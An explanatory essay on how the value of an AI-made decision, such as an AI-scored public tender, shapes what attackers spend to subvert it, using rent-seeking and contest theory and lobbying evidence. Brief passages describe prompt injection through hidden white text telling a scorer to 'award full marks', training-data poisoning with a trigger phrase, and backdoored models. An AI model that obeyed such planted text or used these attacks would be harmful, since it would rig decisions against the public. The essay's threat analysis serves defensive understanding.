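# How the stakes of an AI decision affect what adversaries spend to subvert it

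## What does an adversary gain by subverting an AI decision?

An adversary subverts an AI decision by deliberately making the system decide in the adversary's favour, against the interest of the people it decides for. The adversary may be a company bidding for public work, a borrower with a weak application, a seller who wants a higher place in search results, or a gambler whose payout depends on how a program reads the news. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a close equivalent called an integrity violation, in which an attacker forces a system to work against its intended objectives and produce the output the attacker wants. The taxonomy separates integrity violations from attacks that knock a system offline or extract private information from it.

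Economists ask what the same act is worth to the person who commits it. The answer depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse, and a single hypothetical tender can illustrate the differences.

### A tender worth 100 million euros

Suppose a city has set aside €100 million for a new tram line, and four construction firms bid to build it. An AI system scores the bids on price, quality and delivery time, and the highest score wins. The winner will collect the €100 million, spend most of it on steel, wages and machinery, and end up €10 million better off than if it had put the same crews on its next best project.

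The €100 million is the total value of the decision, meaning the money it directs. A bidder gains only €10 million from winning rather than losing, and this is its swing value, written V. Swing value varies between parties. A firm with a full order book would have to turn away other profitable work to build the tram, so its V might be €2 million, while a firm facing bankruptcy might value the contract at well over €10 million. Parties that never bid can have a swing value too, such as a cement supplier with an exclusive deal with one of the four firms.

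The public's loss is separate from V. If the cheating firm's bid was nearly as good as the best one, the city may lose €1 million in quality. If the firm cannot build tram lines, the city may spend €40 million relaying the track. V is €10 million in both cases. The city's possible loss indicates how much protection is worth buying, but V is the better guide to how hard someone will try to subvert the decision.

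Albania has announced something close to this arrangement. According to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025), an AI system named Diella was to manage and award all public tenders for government contracts with private companies. The plan now looks more modest. In a speech published in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a release from the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency, Prime Minister Edi Rama said Diella would supervise technical specifications, budget ceilings and the evaluation of bids. The release adds that humans will still make the decisions. Rama said the government was ready to begin building the new system, and the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.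 Albanian bidders therefore do not yet seem to have an automated award to attack.

### Where an adversary can spend

A firm that wants to win the tram contract unfairly can spend money to compromise the inputs the system reads, the data it was trained on, the model and the computers it runs on, or the people who build, run or overrule it.

The inputs are the easiest to reach, since the bidder writes its own bid. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an AI system reads so that it follows them instead of its operator's instructions. A bidder could try this by writing "award full marks" in white text on a white page of the bid. Vassilev and colleagues call the attack indirect when the instructions are in a document or web page that the system takes in as it works, and direct when the system's user types them. They say the attack is possible because large language models, the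 programs behind most AI that reads and writes text, take in data and instructions through the same channel. A sentence in an annex can therefore act as a command. A bidder could also manipulate the inputs without using commands, by learning which phrases earn marks and repeating them, or by planting flattering articles on websites where the system checks a firm's record.

Data poisoning means planting material in an AI system's training data to change how it later behaves. Developers gather much of that data from the public web, sometimes by following a published list of addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and replace their contents. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoned data can make a system change its behaviour in response to a particular word or phrase, and that poisoning a relatively small portion of the dataset may be enough. The tram bidder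 could use its own trading name as the phrase. But the firm has to pay long before the city publishes the tender, so poisoning better suits a company that expects to bid many times.

An attacker can also target the model itself. Many developers build on models that other organisations have trained, so an attacker can offer one with a hidden flaw and wait for someone to adopt it. Researchers have found that such flaws can persist through further training, including safety training. Or the attacker can break into the server that stores the model's scores and change them directly.

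A bidder has no reason to limit itself to attacks on machine learning. It could also target the engineer who sets the weights for price and quality, the official who uploads the bids, the manager who can set the ranking aside, or the panel that hears appeals. The taxonomy from Vassilev and colleagues does not cover these people, because it deals with attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning.

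IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened him with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The agency's director and deputy director face charges, but nobody has been indicted, and Diella's own development was not among the tenders in question. The case is not evidence that anyone has tampered with the AI, but it suggests why a procurement system could be untrustworthy if the office that maintains it is corrupt.

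### When an attack pays

Whichever route the firm takes, the arithmetic has the same form. Write ΔP for the success gain, which is how much the firm's effort raises its probability of getting the decision it wants. The attack pays when

ΔP × V > cost of the attack + expected penalty,

where the expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by how much the punishment would hurt.

Suppose the four tram bids are about equally good, so an honest firm has a 25% chance of winning. An attack would raise that to 65%, a success gain of 0.40, so the expected gain is 0.40 × €10 million, or €4 million. The attack costs €500,000. The firm also has a 10% chance of being caught, and the fines and the ban from later tenders would cost it €15 million, so the expected penalty is €1.5 million. Subtracting the attack cost and the expected penalty from the expected gain leaves the firm €2 million ahead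 on average.

With the other numbers held fixed, and a profit of 10% on every contract, the size of the contract decides the matter:

| Contract | Swing value V | Expected gain (0.40 × V) | Cost plus expected penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €1 million | €0.4 million | €2 million | −€1.6 million |
| €50 million | €5 million | €2 million | €2 million | zero |
| €100 million | €10 million | €4 million | €2 million | €2 million |
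| €1 billion | €100 million | €40 million | €2 million | €38 million |

In practice, a city would presumably guard a billion-euro tender more closely than a smaller one, which would raise both the cost of the attack and the risk of being caught.

The success gain also varies between bidders. A firm with a 90% chance of winning honestly can raise its chances by at most 10 percentage points, worth €1 million here, while a firm with a 5% chance can raise them by up to 95 points, worth €9.5 million. If both would profit equally from the contract, the weaker bidder has far more reason to cheat, and it is often the bidder whose victory would cost the city most.

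The condition is an old one in computer security. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, modelled a thief who breaks into an organisation's computers from outside. The thief's expected profit from one theft is the chance that the attack succeeds times the loot, minus the chance of conviction times the fine, which includes the money value of any other punishment and of confiscated loot. For the attack to be worthwhile, this profit must cover the cost of finding and exploiting a weakness. The model uses the probability of success, rather than the rise in probability, ΔP, used for the tender, because a thief who does not attack gets nothing, whereas an honest bidder may still win. It also allows for a thief who uses the same weakness against one victim after another, in which case the return on finding it can be far larger than the loot from any one theft.

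Recent work on AI uses the same logic. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, assume that attackers strike only when expected profits exceed costs, and argue that AI is changing this calculation by making attacks cheaper. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) adds the defender. It leaves out punishment and treats attacking as a strategy favoured only while its expected payoff is positive. If an attack costs c and success brings b, the attack stops paying once the defender's chance of detecting and blocking it reaches 1 − c/b. For example, an attack that costs €500,000 and could bring in €1 million stops being worthwhile when the defender stops half of all attempts. If the same attack could bring in €10 million, the defender has to stop 95% of attempts, and for €100 million, 99.5%.

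All of these models assume an adversary who wants money and calculates whether an attack will be profitable. Schechter and Smith exclude terrorists because a terrorist may accept a financial loss. A foreign government that wants the tram project to fail would likewise have a swing value that can't be calculated from the contract, and it might spend more than any bidder.

### What attackers spend and what success costs

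A firm's attacker budget is the most it can rationally spend on subverting the tender. In the example, that is the €4 million expected gain minus the €1.5 million expected penalty, or €2.5 million, provided the firm has or can raise that much. A small contractor with €200,000 in the bank and no backer has a budget of €200,000.

A budget limits what the firm can spend, but what it actually spends depends on the price of success. Security researchers measure that price as the cost to break, which Schechter and Smith define as the cost of finding and exploiting a weakness in the system. It depends on the system and its defences. Schechter and Smith point out that the figure is most useful to an organisation that also knows how much security it needs. To work that out, the organisation has to estimate what thieves would be willing to pay, which depends on the adversary and the prize.

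Confusing the firm's budget with its actual spending leads to bad inferences. If a hidden line of text that costs €1,000 to write is enough to win the tram contract, the firm will spend €1,000, even when the contract is ten times as large. An observer who recorded only the spending would conclude that stakes do not matter, although the firm's budget had grown more than tenfold. If the only workable attack costs €3 million, the firm, with its budget of €2.5 million, spends nothing and looks honest. If the contract then doubles to €200 million, with the same odds and penalty, the budget rises to €6.5 million and spending jumps from zero to €3 million. Spending should rise smoothly with V only where each extra euro buys a little more chance of winning, as it may in a long campaign to cultivate officials.

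Recorded attacks may have been cheap because the systems were weak. If no attacks are on record, the systems may have been strong, the penalties may have scared adversaries off, or nobody may have looked. We can't tell from either record alone how much adversaries would spend if they had to.

### Rent and rent-seeking

Economists have studied this kind of spending for decades as rent-seeking. A rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. The tram winner's €10 million is a rent because the firm's crews and machines would have stayed on the job for €10 million less. Rent-seeking is spending resources to capture existing value, through influence or manipulation, rather than to create value. If a firm spends €300,000 on engineers who find a cheaper route for the track, the city is better off, even if the firm's only motive was to win. The city gets nothing if the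 firm instead spends that money on making the scoring system misread its bid.

Rent-seeking can occur without a crime or a corrupt official. In 1974 the economist Anne Krueger published an analysis of India's import licences, which the authorities allotted to firms in proportion to their production capacity. This mechanical rule gave firms a reason to spend money on extra plant to obtain more licences, even if they never produced more. An AI system that scores bids by a consistent method gives bidders a similar reason to find out what raises their scores.

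A larger rent should attract more spending, but how much more is unclear. If the swing value of an AI's decision rises from €10 million to €100 million, spending on subverting it might rise in proportion, more slowly, or hardly at all. Formal models of contests between rivals give answers that are hard to reconcile with the Tullock puzzle, the observation that interest groups spend very little on influence compared with the value of the policies at stake.

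## How much does rent-seeking theory say an attacker will spend?

The theory of rent-seeking began with economists' surprisingly small estimates in the 1950s of what monopolies and tariffs cost a country. One estimate for the United States put the loss from monopoly at 0.07% of national product. The method counted only the sales that high prices prevented and treated the extra money customers paid as a transfer, at no cost to society.

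The economist Gordon Tullock objected in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) that firms spend real resources to obtain such transfers. His later essay *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003) gives the example of a firm in a fiercely competitive industry that would earn $100 if its rivals disappeared. The firm spends $99 to drive them out, so its accounts show a profit of only $1. Tullock included theft because thieves invest in stealing and their targets invest in stopping them. Theft is the closest parallel to an attack on an AI system, which defenders also try to stop.

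Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) and estimated how much the rents were worth. Rents of all sorts came to about 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and rents from import licences alone came to about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968. Krueger did not measure what people spent to win these rents, but thought it would be surprising if nobody competed for prizes that large.

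Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, assumed that pursuing a monopoly is a competitive trade like any other. Firms keep spending until an extra dollar adds only a dollar to their expected winnings, and on average nobody makes a profit. If ten firms have equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million, each spends $100,000, for a total of $1 million. Economists use the term "rent dissipation" for the share of a prize that rivals together spend competing for it. In Posner's account it is 100%, so the four firms bidding for the tram contract, with a swing value of €10 million each, would spend €2.5 million apiece.

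Posner also explained why so little of this spending comes to light. Losers do most of it, and their failed campaigns leave no monopoly to study. Bribes hide some of the rest, because a bribe looks like a mere transfer from the firm to the official. Posner and Krueger both pointed out that people will then compete for the posts that attract bribes.

His result depends on free entry and on rivals being able to buy a better chance of winning. Posner noted that trade unions had limited the competition for well-paid membership by reserving places for groups such as members' sons, a status applicants cannot buy. An AI system that scored bidders only on things they could neither change nor fake would likewise give them little to spend money on.

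### Turning spending into a chance of winning

Tullock's "Efficient Rent Seeking" (1980) replaced the assumption of zero profit with a calculation of what each rival would choose to spend. The calculation needs a contest success function, a formula that turns each rival's spending into its probability of winning. If n rivals compete and rival i spends xᵢ, Tullock's formula is

Pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

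The exponent r sets how strongly spending affects each firm's chance of winning. With r = 1, the contest works like a lottery in which every euro buys one ticket, so a firm that spends €2 million against a rival's €1 million wins two times in three. The same firm wins four times in five with r = 2, and 97% of the time with r = 5. With r = 0, spending makes no difference and each firm wins half the time. The value of r would be low for an AI system that scores bids mostly on facts the bidders can't alter, and high for one in which a slightly better-tuned bid reliably wins.

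Each rival chooses xᵢ to make its expected winnings minus its spending, PᵢV − xᵢ, as large as possible. It stops at the point where one more euro would add exactly one euro of expected winnings. In symbols,

r × xᵢʳ⁻¹ × (sum of the others' xⱼʳ) × V / (sum of everyone's xⱼʳ)² = 1

Equal rivals all end up spending the same amount, x. The sum over the others is then (n − 1)xʳ, the sum over everyone is nxʳ, and the condition simplifies to

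x = r(n − 1)V / n²

Multiplying each rival's spending by n gives a total of r(n − 1)V/n. With r = 1, two rivals together spend half the prize and ten spend 90% of it, so the total approaches Posner's full dissipation only when the number of rivals is very large.

For the four tram bidders with r = 1, the formula gives spending of €1.875 million each and €7.5 million in total. Each firm still has a 25% chance of winning, the same as if nobody had spent anything. Its expected gain after campaign spending is €625,000, compared with €2.5 million if none of the four had spent. But a firm that stopped spending alone would do worse, because it could not win while the others were still spending.

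The prize V appears in the formula only as a multiplier. If the contract becomes ten times as valuable to all four firms, each spends ten times as much, and their combined spending stays at 75% of the prize. Tullock and Posner disagree about the size of that share, but both accounts imply that equal rivals increase their spending in proportion to the stakes.

### When the biggest spender always wins

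As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the biggest spender is certain to win and the losers pay too. An AI system that always picks the highest-scoring bid comes close to this if higher spending reliably raises a bid's score.

Suppose two firms compete in this way for a prize worth €10 million to each. Neither can settle on a fixed sum, because a rival who guessed it would spend one euro more and win. In equilibrium, each firm therefore picks an amount at random, with every amount between zero and €10 million equally likely. A firm that spends €4 million then wins 40% of the time, which is worth €4 million on average, the same as it spent. Any other amount in the range also breaks even on average, so neither firm can do better by changing its behaviour.

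Each firm spends €5 million on average, so their combined spending equals the prize on average. In a single contest, the total could be anything from nothing to €20 million, and half the time it is more than the prize.

Even at a moderately high r, Tullock's formula implies that rivals will spend more than the prize is worth. With two rivals, the share of the prize that they together spend rises with r and reaches 100% at r = 2. At r = 3, each spends 75% of the prize for an even chance of winning it, so both expect to lose money. *Rents, dissipation and lost treasures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi, 2005) recounts Tullock's argument that such overspending is possible. Rivals might start small and then keep raising their spending because they can't recover what they have already spent. Rivals who foresaw this would stay out. But if everyone stayed out, anyone who then entered could take the prize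 for almost nothing, so everyone staying out isn't a stable outcome either.

Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi proposed that each rival competes only some of the time. In their solution for two rivals and r above 2, each competes with probability 4/(2 + r) and spends a fraction r/(2 + r) of the prize when it does. At r = 3, each competes 80% of the time and spends 60% of the prize. Both compete in 64% of contests, spending 120% of the prize between them. In 4% of contests neither competes and the prize goes unclaimed. Their combined spending averages 96% of the prize across all contests, so they often spend more than the prize is worth in a single contest, but never on average.

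Münster (2006), in a comment on *Rents, dissipation and lost treasures*, pointed out that Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi's strategies are not an equilibrium. If a rival stays out 20% of the time, a firm can enter with a trivial sum and collect the whole prize in those contests, which beats both of the options they allow. Münster showed that the strategies are an equilibrium if the contest has a suitable minimum spend. At r = 3, for example, a minimum of 30% of the prize is enough to rule out this tactic.

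Some attacks on AI systems probably have a minimum cost, since a half-finished exploit is worth nothing. Where that cost is large relative to the prize, adversaries might leave a valuable target alone for a while because each expects strong competition. *Rents, Dissipation, and Lost Treasures with N Parties* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and Parisi, 2004) reports a related result for larger groups, in which total spending among strong competitors falls because each takes part less often.

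### An attacker against a defender

In all of these contests the rivals want the same prize. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) observe in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* that real contestants are seldom identical. An attacker and a defender differ more than most, because the attacker wants to gain V while the defender wants to avoid a loss, D, which may be much larger or smaller than V.

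Tullock's formula can still describe their contest, and *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) uses a version of it to model AI attack and defence. In the simplest version, with r = 1, an attacker who spends x against a defender who spends d succeeds with probability x/(x + d). An attacker who spends nothing has no chance of success, so this probability is also the success gain ΔP.

If both sides choose at the same time, the attacker spends up to the point where Vd/(x + d)² = 1, and the defender up to the point where Dx/(x + d)² = 1. Dividing one condition by the other gives x/d = V/D, which means that the two sides spend in proportion to what they have at stake. Putting that back into the attacker's condition gives

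x = V²D / (V + D)²

How fast x grows with V depends on what happens to the defence, and three plausible assumptions give very different answers.

**Both stakes rise together.** A bank that uses AI to approve payments loses roughly what a thief gains, so D is about equal to V and the formula reduces to x = V/4. The thief spends €250,000 when €1 million is at stake and €25 million when €100 million is at stake. The bank spends the same amount in each case, and the attack succeeds half the time at either level. Even when the gain and the loss are unequal, multiplying both by the same factor multiplies the attacker's spending by that factor.

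**The defence stays fixed.** A company may buy one AI system with one set of safeguards, and use it for €10,000 invoices and €10 million invoices alike. The attacker then takes d as given and chooses x to maximise Vx/(x + d) − x. The best choice is

x = √(Vd) − d

and nothing at all if V is below d. With d = €10,000, an attacker with €1 million to gain spends €90,000. If the prize rises to €100 million, the attacker spends €990,000. The stakes have grown a hundredfold and the spending elevenfold.

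Spending grows more slowly than the stakes because the attacker's chance of success soon has little room left to rise. With €1 million at stake, the attack already succeeds 90% of the time, and with €100 million at stake, it succeeds 99% of the time. An attacker with €1 million to gain could spend almost the whole million before it lost money on average, but it stops at €90,000 because the next euro would bring in less than a euro. Its attacker budget can therefore be many times what it chooses to spend.

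Strengthening the defence at first makes the attacker spend more. If V is €1 million, attack spending peaks at €250,000, when the defender also spends €250,000. It then falls to zero once the defender spends as much as the prize is worth. A rise in attack spending could therefore mean that the defence has improved.

**Only the attacker's stake rises.** The defender may have little to lose even when the attacker has much to gain. A shopping site whose AI ranks a mediocre kettle first loses a few annoyed customers, while the seller may gain a year's profit. The formula for x equals D multiplied by (V/(V + D))². The fraction in brackets is always below one, so the attacker never spends more than D, however large V is.

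If D is €100,000 and V is €1 million, the attacker spends about €83,000 and wins 91% of the time. If V rises to €10 million, the attacker spends about €98,000 and wins 99% of the time, while the defender's spending drops from about €8,000 to about €1,000. As the attacker's stake grows, the defender has less chance of stopping an attack whose damage it can tolerate, so it spends almost nothing, and the attacker has little reason to spend more.

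These figures assume that both sides choose their spending at the same time. A defender usually has to install its safeguards first, and the attacker can study them before deciding what to spend. A defender who knows this will spend even less when D is much smaller than V. With D at 100 and V at 1,000, the defender spends 2.5, the attacker spends 47.5, and the attack succeeds 95% of the time. The attacker never spends more than half of D, however large V becomes.

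The tram tender can look like this too. If the cheating firm's bid is nearly as good as the best one, the firm gains €10 million and the city loses only €1 million. If we ignore the other bidders and assume that the two sides choose their spending simultaneously, the firm would spend about €830,000 and succeed 91% of the time. D is the loss to whoever pays for the defence, so if that is a software supplier with a small maintenance contract, D could be far below the city's loss.

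With D at 100 and both sides choosing their spending at the same time, raising the prize from 1,000 to 10,000 increases attack spending by less than a fifth. As with the €1,000 line of hidden text in the tram bid, low spending here reflects a weak defence rather than low danger. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know how often attacks succeed.

### How much depends on the formula

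Even with a fixed defence, the square-root rule depends on Tullock's formula for how spending determines the probability of success. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that Tullock's formula belongs to one of two families. In Tullock's family, success depends on the ratio of the two sides' spending, so an attacker who spends one cent defeats a system with no defence. In the other family, success depends on the difference between the two amounts, and a side that spends nothing can still win.

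For example, suppose that an attack has even odds when the attacker spends as much as the defender, and that every extra €1,000 the attacker spends doubles the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). With the defence fixed at €10,000, the attacker spends about €19,400 for a €1 million prize and about €26,100 for a €100 million prize. A hundredfold rise in the stakes raises spending by only a third, because a few more doublings make success almost certain.

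| Assumption | Attack spending at V = €1 million | Attack spending at V = €100 million | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender loses as much as the attacker gains | €250,000 | €25 million | 100 times |
| Defence fixed at €10,000, success depends on the ratio | €90,000 | €990,000 | 11 times |
| Defence fixed at €10,000, each extra €1,000 doubles the odds | €19,400 | €26,100 | 1.3 times |
| Defender loses €100,000 | €82,600 | €99,800 | 1.2 times |

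Theory alone therefore can't give a general rule for how spending rises with V. Predicting spending for a particular AI system requires knowing whether the defender will respond and how quickly extra money improves the attacker's chances.

The models also assume that both sides know the stakes, but a bidder may have only a rough idea of what a contract is worth to a rival or how well a city has protected its scoring system.

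The standard prediction also assumes that adversaries are risk-neutral, meaning they value a 1% chance of €100 million the same as €1 million in cash. Most people would prefer the cash. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson and colleagues, 2022) studies rivals for whom each extra euro matters less than the one before. Such rivals can spend more than the standard prediction on small prizes and less on large ones, so their spending grows more slowly than the prize, even when they are equally matched.

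Finally, the models place no limit on what anyone can spend. The small contractor with €200,000 in the bank can't spend the €1.875 million the formula gives, and a more valuable tram contract won't change what it spends unless it can borrow. If many potential attackers are short of cash, total spending should level off as the stakes rise, though a single well-funded attacker could keep it growing.

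### What people do in laboratory contests

Experimenters can test the theory by giving volunteers money, letting them spend it on chances to win a prize, and comparing their choices with the formula. Sheremeta (2013) examined 30 experiments with the lottery version of the contest, where r = 1, and found that participants typically spent 72% more than the theory predicts. At that rate, two rivals would together use up 86% of the prize instead of half. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that almost 80% of participants in one data set spent more than the predicted amount. In several experiments, participants lost money on average.

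People seem to overspend partly because they like winning. Sheremeta had volunteers compete for money and then for no prize. Some spent money trying to win even without a prize, and these people also spent more when there was one. Other experiments suggest that mistakes, a wish to do better than the other players, and impulsiveness also contribute. The volunteers' budgets seem to matter too. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) notes that in earlier analyses of the same 30 experiments, people overspent most when their budgets were middling relative to the prize, and overspent more when they had more rivals.

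A company with accountants might make fewer of these mistakes than a volunteer, but it could still overspend. Sheremeta's review reports that contests between groups produce even more overspending than contests between individuals.

At high values of r, players spend less than Tullock's formula gives. Millner and Pratt, who first documented overspending in 1989, ran contests between two players at both r = 1 and r = 3. At r = 1 the players together spent 56% of the prize, slightly above the predicted 50%. At r = 3 they spent 84%, well short of the formula's 150%. Making the outcome more sensitive to money raised spending, but the players' combined spending was still less than the prize on average.

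The theory is better at predicting whether spending rises or falls. Sheremeta's review finds that total spending rises with the size of the prize and doesn't fall as more rivals join. It drops when luck plays a larger part. It also drops when the rivals are unequal, because the weaker side cuts back, much as the defender with little to lose does in the model.

These results support the claim that larger prizes attract more spending, although they don't show that spending rises in proportion. The volunteers played for small sums under rules they had been told in advance. Companies that lobby governments compete for far larger prizes under less clear rules, so their spending is a harder test of the theory.

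## Do firms spend more on influence when more is at stake?

Lobbying is the best-measured way of paying to sway a decision. In the United States, lobbyists must report who pays them, how much, and on which issues. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) puts total spending at $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year. Lobbying is legal, so it carries no expected penalty, but a firm still has to decide how much a better chance of winning is worth.

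The results of this spending are much harder to observe. Bombardini and Trebbi point out that a firm's demand may be buried in pages of regulation, and that successful lobbying to block a proposal leaves no visible change in the law. Researchers have therefore looked for unusual cases where they can quantify the gain.

### What a climate bill was worth to each firm

The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it in 2009, but the Senate never did. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, 2019) estimated what the bill was worth to each listed firm that lobbied on it and compared that with what the firm spent on lobbying.

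Lobbying reports don't show whether a firm stood to gain or lose from the bill. Meng explains in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that the two economists worked this out using a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would pass and the price of a bet reflects the odds. They looked at how each firm's shares moved when the odds moved. Suppose the odds rise by 10 percentage points and shares in a steelmaker worth $10 billion fall by 0.5%, after allowing for the wider market. Going from no chance of passage to certainty would then cost the steelmaker about 5% of its value, or $500 million, which is investors' estimate of its swing value, V.

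Firms that stood to gain or lose more spent more on lobbying, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, Rode's institute at the University of Chicago. The student newspaper Daily Nexus reprinted the study's chart, which shows a straight line fitted to spending and the change in firm value. Spending can rise with the stakes without being proportional to them. If firms with almost nothing at stake still spent something, a firm with ten times another's stake would have spent less than ten times as much. Large firms also tend to have more to gain and more to spend, which could explain part of the link.

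emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, a summary from Meng's research group, reports diminishing returns on both sides, so each extra dollar changed the bill's chances by less than the one before. It also reports that lobbying was more effective when it came from firms that expected to lose. Expected winners spent more in total, yet lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chances from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode value the climate damage from those 13 points at $60 billion, while companies spent a little over $700 million on lobbying. Most of that damage would fall on people outside the firms, so it gave the firms little reason to spend more or less.

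In an earlier version of their paper, Meng and Rode estimated that average returns to lobbying on the bill exceeded 400%, or more than $4 of expected value for each dollar spent. This estimate and the 13 points both depend on a model of how rival spending determines a bill's chances. The evidence linking stakes to spending is more reliable because it comes only from market prices and lobbying reports.

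The study also leaves out private firms and advocacy groups, although listed firms accounted for about 86% of the lobbying, according to McMahon's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*. Meng and Rode couldn't be sure how much other events, such as the BP oil spill, affected the bill. And Waxman-Markey was exceptional because it attracted more lobbying than any other policy between 2000 and 2016, according to Skeptical Science's *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*.

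*Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024) found that shares in firms that spent more on lobbying against climate policy rose when Waxman-Markey failed. This gives some support to the idea that the heaviest spenders had the most at stake. The paper also found that firms have recently tried to disguise their climate lobbying, so public records may understate it.

### The 22,000% tax break

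The best-known estimate of the returns to lobbying comes from the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which let US companies bring foreign profits home once at a tax rate of at most 5.25% instead of 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) found that firms lobbying for this tax holiday saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent, a return of 22,000%. Together, 93 large firms spent $283 million on lobbying and saved more than $62 billion in tax, according to a Kansas City news site quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%*.

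Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009) that the estimate was, if anything, conservative, because it counted all the firms' tax lobbying and not just their lobbying for this law. But it also attributes the entire saving to lobbying, which means setting the success gain, ΔP in the tram tender's notation, at 1. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to a University of Kansas release, *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009). If its lobbying raised the chance of the tax break by one percentage point, the expected gain was about $20 million, or $2.35 per dollar spent.

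One point may even be too high for a single firm. The law offered the low rate to any company that brought foreign profits home, and according to the Kansas release, 843 did, nine times as many as the 93. A firm could have spent nothing and saved the same amount, as long as the others got the law passed.

The estimate also comes from a campaign that succeeded. Companies lobbied for another tax holiday in the 2009 stimulus package and failed. Apple, Google and others tried again in 2011, spent $760,000, and gave up the following year. An estimate of a firm's expected return from lobbying has to include campaigns like these, which returned nothing.

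*Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014), which also describes the failed 2011 campaign, attempts a more careful estimate for the 2004 law. It studies 513 politically active firms with overseas operations and measures how much their lobbying grew from 2001–2002 to 2003–2004, when Congress passed the law. A firm with a lot of money abroad might both lobby more and bring more home, which would make lobbying look productive even if it achieved nothing. To deal with this, the paper uses an instrument, a variable that affects lobbying but should have no other connection to how much money a firm brings home. The instrument is the ideology of the member of Congress who had received the most donations from the firm, because a firm with a conservative ally should need to spend less to win a tax cut.

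Chen and colleagues found that, for the median firm, an extra $1 million of lobbying went with $32.35 million in tax savings. This estimate is shaky because the instrument used to produce it predicted lobbying spending too weakly. It scored 2.79 on a standard test for which they cite a minimum of 8.94. When they used total lobbying instead of the increase in lobbying, the instrument scored 39.59 and the estimated saving fell to $7.21 million.

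Even the lower figure is hard to interpret as a return on lobbying. Every firm got the same tax rate, so it isn't clear how a firm could have raised its own saving by lobbying more than other firms did. Both studies also count as savings some tax that firms might never have paid, since companies could put off US tax on foreign profits while they kept the money abroad.

### Small effects on valuable energy policies

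Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, avoided looking only at policies that passed by collecting 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. Kang grouped the largest energy lobbies into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) and estimated how much their spending changed each policy's chance of enactment.

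Lobbying changed a policy's chances by an average of 0.054 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 to 0.415. When coalitions lobbied on both sides of a policy, about 20% of their effects cancelled out, but the effects were tiny even without opposition. Lobbying was still profitable because the policies were so valuable, and the average return after costs was between 137% and 152%. The coal coalition spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth about $802 million to it, so it needed to change a policy's chances by less than 0.04 percentage points to break even.

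As with Waxman-Markey, opponents got more for their money than supporters. Kang cites an earlier explanation that supporters of a policy have to succeed at every stage, from committee to presidential signature, while opponents need to stop it only once. However, the difference disappeared when Kang tried another formula for the effect of spending.

The main weakness is that lobbying reports give each organisation's total spending and don't split it by policy. Kang filled the gap by assuming that each coalition spends on a policy until one more dollar would bring in exactly one dollar of expected benefit, so the estimated policy values partly depend on this assumption. The data include 27 policies with a stated amount of federal spending, mostly for renewable energy, and these averaged $736 million. Encouragingly, Kang's model gives a similar average value, $770 million, for a policy that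 directly affects the renewables coalition.

Kang also warns that the results apply only to policies already before Congress. Lobbyists may have more influence over which proposals get that far.

### Universities and campaign donors

Universities offer a simpler test because what they lobby for has a known dollar value. An earmark is money that Congress directs to a named project, and a university can lobby for one to avoid competing for a research grant. De Figueiredo and Silverman (2002), in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, found that the return depended on who represented the university. The average lobbying university received $11 to $17 per dollar spent if its senator sat on the Senate committee that allocates federal money, and $20 to $36 if its House member sat on the equivalent House committee. Universities without a representative on either committee received roughly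 nothing.

The published version of *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) estimated that 10% more lobbying brought 2.8% more earmark money to universities with a House committee member and 3.5% more to those with a Senate one. Universities with these allies spent less on lobbying than those without them, which fits the reasoning behind Chen and colleagues' instrument and suggests that an ally on the committee partly substitutes for money. Kang argues that the study may overstate returns because it ignores competition between universities and assumes that a university would get no earmarks if it didn't lobby.

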